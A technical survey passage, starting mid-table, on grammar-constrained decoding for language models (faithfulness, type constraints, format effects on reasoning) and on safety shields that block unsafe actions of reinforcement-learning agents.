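| st | 0.1 | yes, if "op" follows | 0.2 |
| go | 0.1 | yes | 0.2 |
| slow | 0.1 | no | 0 |

An ordinary compiler cannot replace the parser here because compilers judge complete programs, so they would reject a valid beginning such as "st" along with an invalid one (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025, *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*).

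Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, prove that any text a grammar-constrained decoder ends with the end-of-text token is valid under the grammar. The decoder allows that token only when the text is already valid, and after each earlier step, the text can still be completed into a valid one.

The proof does not cover output cut off by a time or length limit. The parser checks whether a valid completion exists, but not whether it fits in the remaining tokens. A model can keep adding items to a JSON list until the limit cuts it off, and a list without its closing bracket is invalid. The system then has no valid output to return, as when generate-and-check runs out of time.

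### Tokens that do not match the grammar's symbols

A grammar is written in symbols such as keywords, numbers and brackets, but a model's tokens are frequent pieces of text whose boundaries often don't match those of the symbols.

One symbol can span several tokens. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a small language with the operators "bvand", "bvor" and "bvlshr". After the tokens "b" and "v", the parser is still in the same state, because it advances only when an operator is complete. Engines therefore also use a lexer, which groups characters into symbols and can determine that these three operators are still possible.

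One token can also cover parts of two symbols. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (Li, Rahili and Zhao, 2025) shows a program in which the token "({" contains the end of one grammar segment and the start of the next. An engine that checks only the first part may accept a token whose second part is invalid. The paper's remedy, token healing, removes the overlapping token and requires the next token to begin with the part that matched.

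Checking every token at each step would be slow, since a vocabulary can exceed 100,000 tokens. GreatGramma, the tool presented in *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025), computes in advance which sequences of grammar symbols the tokens can produce from each lexer state. The paper also reports that other tools often crashed or gave incorrect outputs, so the validity proof holds in practice only if the software implements the method correctly.

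Nested structures are harder to prepare for because a parser keeps a stack of unfinished parts, such as open brackets, and the stack can grow without limit. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) proves that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise every stack that accepts a given token. The engine can run such a machine over the current stack and look up a precomputed list of allowed tokens. In tests on Java, Go, Python and JSON, generation was nearly as fast as unconstrained generation.

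Preparing token lists in advance is less useful when the rules change as the program grows. Li, Rahili and Zhao draw a token from the model's probabilities, check it, and draw another only if it fails. Modern models usually write valid code, so the first draw tends to pass. Their method was more than three times as fast as two methods that compile the rules into token lists.

The way a designer writes a grammar also affects speed. Alpay and Senturk prove that two grammars that accept the same texts always allow the same tokens, but one may take far more work to process. For strings of a's and b's, the rule "a letter followed by a string" takes constant work per token. The rule "a string followed by a string" can apply to the same text in many ways, and an engine that records them all does work proportional to the square of the text's length at each new token.

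### Valid, faithful and correct

A text is valid if the grammar accepts it and correct if it does what the user asked. A decoding method is faithful if it produces valid texts in the same proportions as sampling from the model without constraints and discarding the invalid texts would. Faithfulness is a property of the probabilities, so a single text is not enough to tell whether a method is faithful.

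Blocking can produce valid output that is unfaithful to the model's distribution. Suppose a grammar accepts 00000 and every five-digit binary string that starts with 1, for a total of 17 valid strings. If the model gives 0 and 1 equal probability at every step, each of the 32 possible strings has probability 1/32. A faithful method would therefore give each valid string a probability of 1/17.

Blocking produces a different distribution. Both digits are allowed at the first step, so the decoder picks 0 half the time. It must then block 1 at every later step, which leaves only 00000. That string therefore has probability 1/2 instead of 1/17, and each of the other 16 has probability 1/32. The error arises at the first step, even though the decoder blocks nothing there, because it does not account for how often each digit would have led to a valid string.

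*AdapTrack* (Li, Li and Li, 2025) reports the same problem in a real model. In its example, a programmer using PyTorch 2.0 wants to compute the rank of a matrix. The model gives "matrix_rank" a probability of 57 percent, but that function no longer exists in this version. The correct function, "linalg.matrix_rank", is second with 19 percent, and an unrelated function, "matrix_power", has 0.2 percent.

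With blocking, the decoder still allows the token "matrix", because some existing functions start with it. After "matrix_", it blocks "rank", which had over 99 percent of the probability, so "power" becomes the most likely continuation. The probability of "matrix_power" rises from 0.2 percent to 58 percent. The resulting call is valid but computes the wrong thing.

A faithful method would fix this case because the model's second choice is correct, but it will usually return a wrong text when the model's most probable valid text is wrong.

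### The exact correction

To be faithful, the decoder has to multiply each token's probability by its future validity, and then rescale:

new p(v) = p(v) · Φ(v) / Σ p(w) · Φ(w)

where the sum runs over all allowed tokens w. Φ(v) is the probability that the model would end up with a valid text if it wrote freely after the token v.

In the binary example, any continuation after 1 is valid, so Φ(1) = 1. After 0, the model would have to pick 0 four more times, so Φ(0) = 1/16. Multiplying each value by the token's probability of 1/2 gives 1/2 and 1/32, which rescale to 16/17 for 1 and 1/17 for 0. Plain blocking amounts to using the same Φ for every allowed token. Alpay and Senturk prove that a blocking step is faithful only when Φ is equal for all allowed tokens, as do Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026) in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*.

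A semantic probabilistic layer would give the same corrected probabilities if it treated whole texts as its outputs. Computing Φ exactly requires summing the probabilities of every valid continuation, which Nie and colleagues show is #P-hard for grammars in general, even for a model that ignores earlier tokens.

They used languages small enough to enumerate to measure how far leaving Φ out moves the output from the faithful distribution. The distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. For balanced brackets up to three levels deep, blocking with the model Qwen3-8B produced a distribution 0.996 away from the faithful one. On small JSON languages with 3 to 24 valid texts, the distance was 0.17 to 0.68. Speculative decoding, a common speed-up in which the large model checks a draft that takes less compute to produce, does not reduce the distance, because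 it reproduces whatever distribution the blocking creates.

### Approximating the correction

Generate-and-check is faithful and doesn't require computing Φ, but only about one in ten million of the texts Qwen3-8B generated without constraints in the bracket test was valid. Most alternatives start from blocking and try to estimate how much probability each choice will lose later.

**Grammar-aligned decoding.** Kanghee Park and colleagues introduced this approach in 2024 with an algorithm called ASAp. As *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) explains, ASAp starts with estimates of Φ that are too high and lowers them as it discovers invalid continuations. In the binary example, the first text to start with 0 reveals that half the probability is invalid at each of the next four steps. ASAp then lowers its estimate of Φ(0) to 1/16, which corrects the probabilities for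 later texts but not for the first.

ASAp becomes exact with enough samples, but *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) notes that ASAp has to discover each error separately, so it is about as slow as generate-and-check when there are very many possible errors.

**Sequential Monte Carlo** generates many texts in parallel and gives each a weight. When blocking invalid tokens removes half the probability at a step, the text's weight halves. The method periodically copies texts with high weights and drops those with low ones. *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) applied it to language models, using about as much computation as beam search, an older technique that also keeps several partial texts.

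Of 32 sampled binary strings, about 16 would start with 0 and have a final weight of 1/16 each, or 1 in total. The other 16 would keep their full weight of 1 each, so 00000 would get its proper share of 1/17. With only a few strings, the shares can be far off. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to constraints on meaning, with applications including molecular synthesis.

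AdapTrack corrects text during generation by backtracking. In one example, the decoder finds that "rank" is blocked and recalculates the probability of the earlier token "matrix", which falls from 60.46 to 0.55 percent. It then keeps "matrix" with probability 0.55/60.46, or about 0.9 percent, and otherwise goes back and chooses another token.

Li, Li and Li tested AdapTrack on functions renamed in a newer version of the TensorFlow library. Qwen2.5 Coder 7B wrote the right call 7 percent of the time without a constraint, 18 percent with blocking and 55 percent with AdapTrack. On code from GitHub that uses such functions, the figures were 22, 36 and 49 percent. These tasks suit the method unusually well, because the model has often learned the right name but gives an outdated one a higher probability.

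SHIM, a 2026 method by Özgü and colleagues, learns to estimate Φ before the system runs. For each grammar, they let a model write 1,000 texts freely, recording the parser state, the lexer state and the next token at every step, and whether the finished text was valid. They then trained a small statistical model to predict validity from these three features. SHIM only corrects the probabilities of tokens that the parser already allows, so every finished text is still valid.

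The table gives averages over 14 grammars for formulas about binary numbers. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when a method is perfectly faithful.

| Method | Distance from faithful | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking | 0.165 | 2.97 |
| ASAp, 100 samples | 0.351 | 16.62 |
| SHIM, simplest version with all three features | 0.038 | 2.52 |

ASAp scored poorly because Özgü and colleagues limited it to 100 samples, as more would have taken too long. With a full grammar for database queries, ASAp needed about 84 minutes for a single text. SHIM took a few seconds, but on one of the four queries tested it was less faithful than blocking. All these tests used Mistral-7B, an old, small model, and measured how faithful the texts were, not whether they were correct.

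Nie and colleagues tried an estimate that takes less compute and uses only one token of lookahead. It reduced the distance by 14 percent in one bracket test but made results worse for some JSON formats. Exact values of Φ removed the JSON error almost completely, but only for formats with at most 2,000 valid texts.

### Type-constrained code

Grammars for programming languages catch syntax errors, such as missing brackets, but not type errors, such as passing a number to a function that needs text. In tests by Mündler and colleagues, type errors made up 94 percent of the compilation errors in model-written TypeScript, and syntax errors only 6 percent.

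Their type-constrained decoder blocks these errors too. In one example, the model has written "parseInt(num", where "num" is a number and "parseInt" requires text. A grammar would let the model continue with ", 10)", which does not compile. The decoder searches for operations that turn a number into text, finds ".toString()", and allows tokens that lead to it. A grammar alone is not enough for this, because the allowed tokens depend on variables and functions declared earlier in the program.

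Across six models, type constraints cut compilation errors by more than half on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks with tests that check each program. The constraints also raised the number of programs that passed the tests by 3.5 to 5.5 percent. When the models had to repair code that did not compile, the number of working repairs rose by 37 percent.

### When the constraint is narrower than the language

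Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, repeated the experiment with the same six models and constraint and got the opposite result. They gave each program up to 300 seconds or 1,000 tokens, ran each setting ten times, and generated about 100,000 programs. The table shows HumanEval results at a temperature of 0.1, where the model nearly always picks its most probable token.

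| Percent of programs | Pass the tests, free | Pass the tests, constrained | Compile, free | Compile, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 35.7 | 32.0 | 91.8 | 90.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58.4 | 50.5 | 92.6 | 92.7 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 70.4 | 67.6 | 98.3 | 94.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 82.3 | 72.3 | 98.1 | 90.9 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 74.8 | 68.0 | 98.3 | 95.6 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 50.3 | 46.5 | 92.6 | 94.9 |

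The constraint lowered the share of working programs for all six models. It also lowered the share that compiled for four of them, although it was meant to make programs compile. This is partly because constrained programs often hit the time or token limits, which unconstrained programs almost never did. For Qwen-2.5-32B, this happened in 3.5 percent of cases, which explains only about a third of the ten-point drop. Unconstrained generation still did better at higher temperatures, except for two weaker models at the highest temperature, where the difference was not significant. On MBPP, Qwen-2.5-32B fell from 79.5 to 70.1 percent.

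Biagiola and colleagues explain the result by comparing three languages, where a language is a set of programs. The model language contains the programs the model is reasonably likely to write, the target language contains the programs the TypeScript compiler accepts, and the constraint language contains the programs the decoder allows. A constraint is sound if it allows only programs in the target language, and complete if it allows every program in that language. They use "alignment" to mean the overlap of the three languages, not whether an AI system shares human goals.

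The TypeScript constraint is nearly sound but far from complete. It does not support imports, user-defined types or calls to functions that appear later in the file. It would have rejected 982 (23 percent) of the 4,231 compiling programs that Gemma-2-2B wrote without it.

One task was to count even and odd palindromes. The model began a call to a function named "isPalindrome", which it would normally have defined later in the program. The decoder blocked the name after "is" because no such function existed yet, so the model completed it as "isNaN", an unrelated built-in function. It then wrote a helper function that nothing called. The program had correct types but gave wrong answers. In other cases, the model repeated the same tokens until it reached the limit.

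A more faithful decoder would reduce this harm but could not remove it, because the constraint excludes the program the model would otherwise have written. A designer can instead change the model or the constraint.

Biagiola and colleagues trained the models further with a reward for programs that the constraint accepts. This raised Qwen-2.5-32B's constrained score on HumanEval from 72.3 to 77.6 percent, still below the 82.0 percent that the same retrained model reached without the constraint. For Gemma-2-2B, the gap between constrained and unconstrained scores closed, but mainly because the programs it wrote without the constraint got worse. The reward depended only on types, so training also favoured well-typed programs that did not work.

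The test of a complete constraint used TOML, a simple format for configuration files. The models had to produce TOML documents from 100 descriptions. A second constraint was identical except that it did not allow a space before an equals sign. Documents can still express all the same data without that space.

| Documents exactly right (percent) | Free | Complete grammar | No space before "=" |
|---|---|---|---|
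| Gemma-2-2B | 31.3 | 48.1 | 28.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 40.3 | 41.3 | 39.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next-80B | 62.5 | 62.5 | 1.9 |

The complete grammar helped the smallest model most, because about 40 percent of the documents it generated without constraints were invalid. The largest model almost never made syntax errors, so there was little to correct. But forbidding one optional space ruined its output, probably because it had learned to write that space nearly every time. Banning comments made no difference to any of the models. A designer therefore has to check which of the model's learned patterns a constraint disrupts, as well as what content it excludes.

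Even the complete TOML grammar cannot detect duplicate keys. When Qwen-2.5-32B generated 1,000 documents without constraints, 102 were invalid, and 66 of those contained this error.

Another way to get a complete constraint is to choose a simpler target language. Li, Rahili and Zhao designed sLua, a reduced version of Lua with explicit types, to generate video game rules. Their decoder can produce every sLua program that satisfies the language's rules. They also prove that, with further restrictions on which functions it may call, a program will finish without a runtime error, although the resulting game may still be bad.

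### Why the two TypeScript results differ

A third test helps explain why the two groups disagree. Li, Li and Li used the same type constraint after fixing several bugs and making it faster, and they restarted a program whenever the checker stalled. With other, mostly smaller models, blocking had mixed effects. On HumanEval, it lowered Qwen2.5 Coder 7B from 65.4 to 64.2 percent and raised DeepSeek Coder 6.7B from 44.7 to 47.2. On MBPP, it raised DeepSeek Coder from 36.4 to 60.0 percent and lowered two other models by 3 to 5 points. With AdapTrack, all four models matched or beat free generation on HumanEval, and two did so on MBPP.

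This suggests that stalls and software faults caused some of the harm that Biagiola and colleagues measured. Their retraining experiment also supports this, since it reduced crashes by about three percentage points for Qwen-2.5-32B. But the missing language features remain a problem even in well-made software, and the gain that Mündler and colleagues reported was small enough for such details to reverse it. The evidence does not support adding this constraint to a strong model to get better programs. The case for complete grammars is stronger, particularly with small models or formats in which any syntax error causes serious problems.

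### Whether fixed formats harm reasoning

A format can also interfere with the model's reasoning. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) describes an influential 2024 study by Tam and colleagues, which found that strict formats lowered performance on reasoning tasks by 10 to 30 percent. One cause is that a format can force the model to fill in the answer before working it out.

In *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that had to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and could write only a JSON object with an "answer" field. It wrote 27, which is the value of 2x − 1. When it could first write an unconstrained draft, it gave the correct answer, 14.

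Researchers disagree about whether accuracy falls because the decoder blocks tokens that would break the format or because the prompt asks for the format. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separated the two effects by asking models for a format with and without blocking. Across six open models, three reasoning tasks and four formats, the instruction alone lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and blocking lowered it by a further 1.6. Of the 39 combinations with a significant loss or gain, 36 showed it without blocking.

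Reddy and colleagues found the reverse on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Describing the JSON format in the prompt lowered their six models' scores by 0.2 to 5.2 points, and blocking lowered them by another 9 to 28 points. The 14-billion-parameter model fell from 76.0 percent to 70.8 percent with the instruction and to 47.6 percent with blocking. The format put a field for the steps before the field for the answer, so the model could reason before answering.

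The two results are closer than they look, because the first study's average of 1.6 points covers all tasks and formats. On MATH500 with JSON, the combination used in the second study, the first study's six open models lost an average of 6.6 points without blocking and 11.0 with it. So blocking mattered there, though much less than Reddy and colleagues found.

Scoring may account for part of the remaining difference. Lee and colleagues noticed that automatic matching often missed correct mathematical answers written in another notation, which exaggerated the loss, so they had a language model compare the answers instead. The models that Reddy and colleagues tested were also mostly older and smaller.

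Stronger models generally lose less accuracy to format requirements. Three of the four commercial models that Lee and colleagues tested lost none on average when asked for a format without token blocking, and some gained. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89 percent with or without JSON, while the smaller Haiku fell from 80.7 to 52.5 percent when JSON replaced an equally detailed prompt in prose. A strong model can still lose accuracy on problems near the limit of its ability. On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2 to 91.0 percent with JSON.

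Both sides of the dispute recommend letting the model reason freely and applying the format afterwards. Lee and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by having the model answer in ordinary text and then rewrite the answer in the required format. Letting the model think before giving a formatted answer also worked.

Reddy and colleagues block tokens only in the second stage, when the draft is already in the model's context. The draft makes the required brackets and field names more probable, so blocking changes the model's probabilities less. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, this raised a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 15 to 39 percent. On MATH500, the 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 47.6 to 58.6 percent, well below the 76.0 percent it reached without a required format. Since the model had already reasoned freely in the draft, much of that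 gap probably arises when it copies the answer into JSON or when the answer is scored.

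## Shields that restrict a reinforcement-learning agent's actions

A shield uses a rule and a model of the environment to block or replace an agent's unsafe actions before the agent takes them. Checking beforehand matters because a car cannot undo running a red light, whereas a program can discard an invalid text and generate another.

Most work on shields concerns reinforcement learning, in which an agent adjusts its policy, or way of choosing actions, to collect more reward. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) explains that the agent has to balance using the best actions it has found with exploring others. Exploration can be dangerous, because an agent that learns only from penalties has to crash, perhaps many times, before it learns to avoid crashing. Even then, the penalty is a soft constraint, which discourages crashes but doesn't rule them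 out.

### Safety and liveness

Designers often write rules about behaviour in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "always", F means "eventually" and X means "at the next step". Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, use the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. It must never run dry or overflow, and after each switch the inflow valve must keep its new setting for three seconds, to limit wear:

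- G(level > 0)
- G(level < 100)
- G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)), plus the same rule with "open" and "close" swapped

These are all safety properties. Any violation shows after finitely many steps, and nothing that happens later can repair it.

"The car eventually arrives", or F(arrived), is a liveness property. No finite run violates it, because the car could still arrive later, so a shield cannot enforce it by blocking any single action. An agent that never moves can also satisfy many safety properties without achieving its goal.

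Adding a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses such a rule in the video game Seaquest, where a submarine rescues divers. The submarine must surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver, so any violation can be detected by the 31st step after the pickup.

### Turning a rule into a game

Alshiekh and colleagues build a shield in three steps. They first translate the rule into an automaton, a machine with a finite number of states that changes state as events occur. For the valve rule, the states record whether the valve is open and how long ago it last switched. Switching too early leads to an error state.

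The designer then supplies a cautious model of the environment. It must include everything the real environment can do, and it may include more. In the tank model, between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in while the valve is open. The model leaves out how the heater's energy use depends on the water level, because that is irrelevant to the rule. The agent learns this relationship by trial and error.

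The last step combines the automaton and the model into a game between the agent and the environment. For the tank, this game has 602 states. The agent loses if the game reaches an error state. To solve the game, a program marks every error state as losing. It then marks each state in which every available action could lead to a losing state, and repeats this until it finds no more. The remaining states are winning. The shield allows exactly those actions that lead to another winning state whatever the environment does within the limits of the model.

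The resulting shield for the tank stops the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because the valve would have to stay open for three seconds and could add 6 litres if nothing flowed out. When the water runs low, the shield opens the valve and keeps it open until the level reaches 4 litres. Closing it at that level leaves at least 1 litre after three seconds.

Alshiekh and colleagues proved two properties of such shields. First, as long as the environment behaves as modelled, every run satisfies the rule and the agent always has at least one allowed action. Second, the shield interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if some environment that fits the model could then cause a violation no matter what the agent did next. Neither proof depends on how the agent learns or how well it performs.

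### A braking car

Suppose a car is approaching a red light and must not cross the stop line. At each step it can raise its speed by 1, lower it by 1 or keep it the same, and it then moves a distance equal to its new speed. In the cautious model, the light stays red.

A car that brakes as hard as it can from speed v covers (v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 = v(v − 1)/2 before it stops. A state is therefore winning if the distance to the line is at least v(v − 1)/2. At distance 6 and speed 3, the options are:

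| Action | New speed | New distance | Distance needed to stop | The shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 4 | 2 | 6 | blocks it |
| Hold speed | 3 | 3 | 3 | allows it |
| Brake | 2 | 4 | 1 | allows it |

Accelerating would bring the car to 2 short of the line at a speed of 4. That would not yet break the rule, but even with full braking the car would move 3 in the next step and cross the line. If the car holds its speed instead, the shield will force it to brake from then on, and it will stop exactly at the line.

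Now suppose the road is icy and the brakes lower the speed only at every second step. The shield still uses the dry-road model, so it again allows the car to hold its speed. At distance 3 and speed 3, the car starts to brake. If the first attempt has no effect, the car reaches the line still at speed 3. The next attempt lowers the speed to 2, and the car crosses. If the first attempt works and the second does not, the car reaches distance 1 and crosses on the next step. The car crosses in both cases because the shield's model is wrong for an icy road, even though the shield applied its rule correctly at every step.

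The construction by Alshiekh and colleagues can make this failure worse. The shield only has to work in environments that fit the model, so the construction counts any departure from the model as a win for the agent. After such a departure, the shield allows every action, including accelerating.

A designer could include ice in the model by assuming that any braking attempt may fail, though never two in a row. A car at speed 3 might then travel 3 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 9 before stopping, three times as far as on a dry road. The shield would keep the car safe on ice but make it brake much earlier on dry roads.

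### Shields before and after the agent's choice

A shield placed before the agent gives it a list of allowed actions to choose from. This requires a learning algorithm that can accept such a list, as Pranger and Könighofer (2026) note in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*. A shield placed after the agent checks its chosen action and replaces it if it is unsafe. This works with any algorithm, and even with a policy that no longer learns, but the replacements can distort what an agent learns.

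The distortion arises because the agent chose one action and the environment responded to another. The designer can penalize the blocked action, which teaches the agent to avoid it but does not guarantee that it will. The designer can instead give the blocked action the reward that the replacement earned. The agent may then keep choosing the unsafe action, because the shield always substitutes a safe one. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that in both cases the shield has to stay on after training.

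An experiment with a two-player version of the computer game Snake supports this. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, found that agents performed better during training when they had a shield. In most of their experiments, however, policies learned with a shield behaved less safely once it was removed than policies trained without one, even when the agent was penalized for blocked actions.

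In one of the original experiments, Alshiekh and colleagues trained a neural network to drive a simulated car clockwise around a block in a 480-by-480-pixel area. At each step, the car moved 3 pixels and could turn by up to 7.5 degrees. The shield's only input was which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall. It took two seconds to compute the shield. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded car, which was still crashing at the end of training.

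In these tests the shield had reliable information about a simple world. In the Seaquest test, for example, the agent had only the screen image, while the shield received the oxygen level, depth and number of divers directly from the simulator. A real car's shield would have to rely on sensors and on a neural network to interpret their data.

### Large environments

A shield computed in advance has to cover every combination of state and action, and these grow exponentially in number as variables are added. Pranger and Könighofer's software makes shields easier to add to standard learning programs, but it lists every state explicitly, so it works only for small environments. The user still has to supply the model, except for a family of grid worlds for which the software generates one automatically.

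Könighofer and colleagues avoid the full computation by checking at runtime only what could happen in the next k steps. This suits an agent that has time between decisions, such as a robot driving down a corridor towards a junction. But k must be large enough. In the braking example, a one-step look-ahead would let the car accelerate at distance 6, because it would not cross the line until the step after that. The method also has no upper limit on computing time, so the agent needs a safe way to wait if the check is late.

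### Limits on the probability of harm

In many environments, every useful action carries some risk, so a shield that blocks actions with any chance of disaster may block almost everything. The natural alternative is a risk limit, such as "the probability of ever reaching a bad state is at most 1 percent". The environment is usually modeled as a Markov decision process, which gives the probability of each next state for every state and action.

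A common shield design checks each action separately. It calculates the risk of taking the action and then behaving as safely as possible, and blocks the action if that risk is too high. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that such checks can let the total risk over a whole run exceed the limit, because small risks add up.

One of their examples can be pictured as a route with three stages. At each of the first two, the agent can take a shortcut with a 10 percent chance of disaster or a detour with none. The third stage has an unavoidable 10 percent risk. Suppose the limit is 20 percent. Taking the first shortcut and then the detour has a total risk of 1 − 0.9² = 19 percent, so the shield allows the shortcut. If the agent survives, the risk from taking the second shortcut and completing the third stage is also 19 percent, so the shield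 allows that shortcut too. But an agent that takes both has a total risk of 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1 percent. Pranger and Könighofer's software applies this kind of test, so its threshold limits the risk of each choice, not of the whole run.

### No shield can be both safe and fully permissive

A shield for a risk limit should ideally be both safe and maximally permissive. A safe shield keeps any agent within the limit. A maximally permissive shield never interferes with an agent that would stay within the limit anyway. The shields of Alshiekh and colleagues have both properties when the limit is zero. Heck and colleagues proved that for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, a five-state environment exists in which no shield has both.

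The proof uses an example with two branches. Suppose the limit on the total risk of disaster is 50 percent. The agent is sent left or right with equal probability, and on each side it can take a safe action or a risky one that always ends in disaster. An agent that takes the risky action on only one side, whether left or right, has a total risk of 50 percent, which is within the limit. An agent that takes it on both sides is certain to end in disaster.

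Suppose an agent arrives on the left and chooses the risky action. The shield has no information about what this agent would have done on the right. If it blocks the action, it interferes with agents that would have been safe on the right and were therefore within the limit. If it allows the action, it has to block the risky action on the right to stay safe, which interferes with agents that take the risk only there.

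Heck and colleagues describe several compromises. A pessimistic shield is designed for the case where the agent acts as badly as possible on the other branch, so it blocks the risky action on both sides. An optimistic shield is designed for the best case and allows the action on both sides, which can lead to certain disaster. A designer can also divide the permitted risk in advance, for example by allowing the risky action with a probability of up to 0.3 on the left and 0.7 on the right. The total risk is then at most 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.5, and allowing any further policy would make the shield unsafe.

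To build such a shield for larger problems, Heck and colleagues start with one that allows only the safest actions. They then go through a log of the agent's choices and allow each one if even the most dangerous agent that the shield would then permit stays within the limit. The order matters because allowing an unimportant choice early can leave too little room under the limit for a more useful one later.

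The table shows results for agents trained only to collect reward. Each of the last three columns gives the risk with the shield on, followed in brackets by the share of the agent's actions that the shield allowed.

| Task and risk limit (percent) | Risk without a shield | Zero-risk shield | Step-by-step shield | Shield built from logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management, 1 | 47.9 | 0 (77.1) | 47.9 (100) | 1.0 (79.2) |
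| Drone delivery, 20 | 24.0 | 0 (20.7) | 24.0 (100) | 20.0 (65.6) |
| Slippery corridor, 20 | 12.5 | 0 (2.0) | 12.5 (73.5) | 12.5 (96.8) |

In the power-management task, the agent serves as many requests as it can before a battery runs out. No single action added enough risk for the step-by-step shield to block it, so the agent ended up with 48 times the permitted risk. In the corridor, the agent was within the limit even without a shield, yet the zero-risk shield blocked 98 percent of its actions. With the shield built from logs, the agent stayed within the limit in all three tasks, though this shield's advantage over the zero-risk shield was small in the power-management task.

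### Unknown probabilities

All these calculations require the true probabilities, which designers rarely have. Designers can estimate the probabilities from samples, but an estimate can be badly wrong about rare events. If an action has caused no crash in 100 trials, the simplest estimate of its risk is zero, but a standard 95 percent confidence interval includes any risk up to 3.6 percent. After 10,000 trials without a crash, the upper end falls to about 0.04 percent.

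*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) builds shields from such intervals. The method assumes the most harmful probabilities that the intervals allow. If the intervals contain all the true values, any agent that uses the shield stays within the risk limit. In the tests, the intervals contain them with at least 95 percent confidence.

Their shield also gives the agent a risk budget. With each action, the agent specifies how much of the budget to reserve for each possible next state, and the worst-case average of these amounts must not exceed the remaining budget. In the two-branch example, an agent could reserve 1 for the left branch and 0 for the right. This lets every safe agent carry out its plan. It does not contradict the impossibility theorem, because the agent now specifies in advance how it would divide the risk between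 the branches.

In tests on a media-streaming task, a grid world and a version of Pac-Man, these robust shields met the required level of safety. Shields that used simple estimates often failed to meet it when the number of samples was small or moderate. The robust shields earned less reward at first because wide intervals make many actions look dangerous. In one Pac-Man variant, the smaller samples left the intervals so wide that no shield could meet the limit.

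Sampling alone cannot prove that an event is impossible, so Hamel-De le Court and colleagues assume either that the designer has a list of all possible next states or that every possible event has at least some minimum probability. They take their samples from a simulator, where a crash does no harm.

Goodall and Belardinelli's RECREG method can learn while the agent acts. It trains one policy to collect reward and a backup policy to avoid violations. Before each action, the shield estimates the risk of taking it and then handing control to the backup. If this risk exceeds that step's threshold, the backup acts instead. The thresholds for all steps add up to no more than the overall limit, which prevents risk from accumulating as it does with step-by-step shields.

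When the probabilities are known, this guarantee holds from the start of training, as long as the backup policy is safe enough in every starting state. In that setting, RECREG collected more reward than a budget-based shield on all four tasks. On one grid world, RECREG scored 26.3 and the budget-based shield scored 19.0, probably because dividing a budget among many possible next states makes learning harder. When the probabilities are unknown, the guarantee holds only after the agent has tried every action in every state many times, so it does not cover early training. In practice, RECREG reached the required safety level in nearly all the small environments tested, and most of the shortfalls were in the larger ones.

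### Repairing a rule whose assumptions fail

Intervals account for limited data, but not for changes in the environment after the data are collected. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) handles such changes by revising the specifications while the system runs. Each specification has the form "if these assumptions about the environment hold, the system guarantees the following". A monitor checks the assumptions at every step.

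Their main example is a pump in a mine. The pump must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, which could explode. The designer assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, no action satisfies both rules.

When the monitor detects this, it pauses the agent. A learning program weakens the assumptions until they fit what has happened, and a second program checks whether the system can still keep its guarantees. If it cannot, the learning program weakens the guarantees too. In the mine, the repaired rule is to pump when the water is high unless there is methane. The system then computes a new shield and continues.

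| Percent of runs that satisfy the rules | Assumption holds | Assumption fails | Reward when it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning agent, no shield | 0 | 0 | −672 |
| Learning agent, fixed shield | 100 | 0 | −747 |
| Learning agent, adaptive shield | 100 | 100 | −765 |
| Fixed controller with the repaired rules | 100 | 100 | −1,018 |

The adaptive shield restored full compliance with little loss of reward. Compliance under two other methods, which enforced the rules only through training, fell from 100 percent to 1 percent when the assumption failed.

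However, "satisfy the rules" means satisfy the repaired rules, which are weaker than the originals. The mine can now flood while methane is present. Weakening the methane rule instead would also have removed the conflict, but the pump would have run in explosive gas. A designer therefore needs to decide in advance which guarantees the program may weaken.

The mine example also shows how a shield can support a liveness property. Georgescu and colleagues added the goal that high water always clears eventually. The checking program reported that this was impossible under the original assumptions, because methane might never disperse and the pump would then never run. They had to assume as well that there will always be another methane-free period of at least two steps. The shield then blocks any action that would put the goal out of reach, but the agent still has to achieve it.

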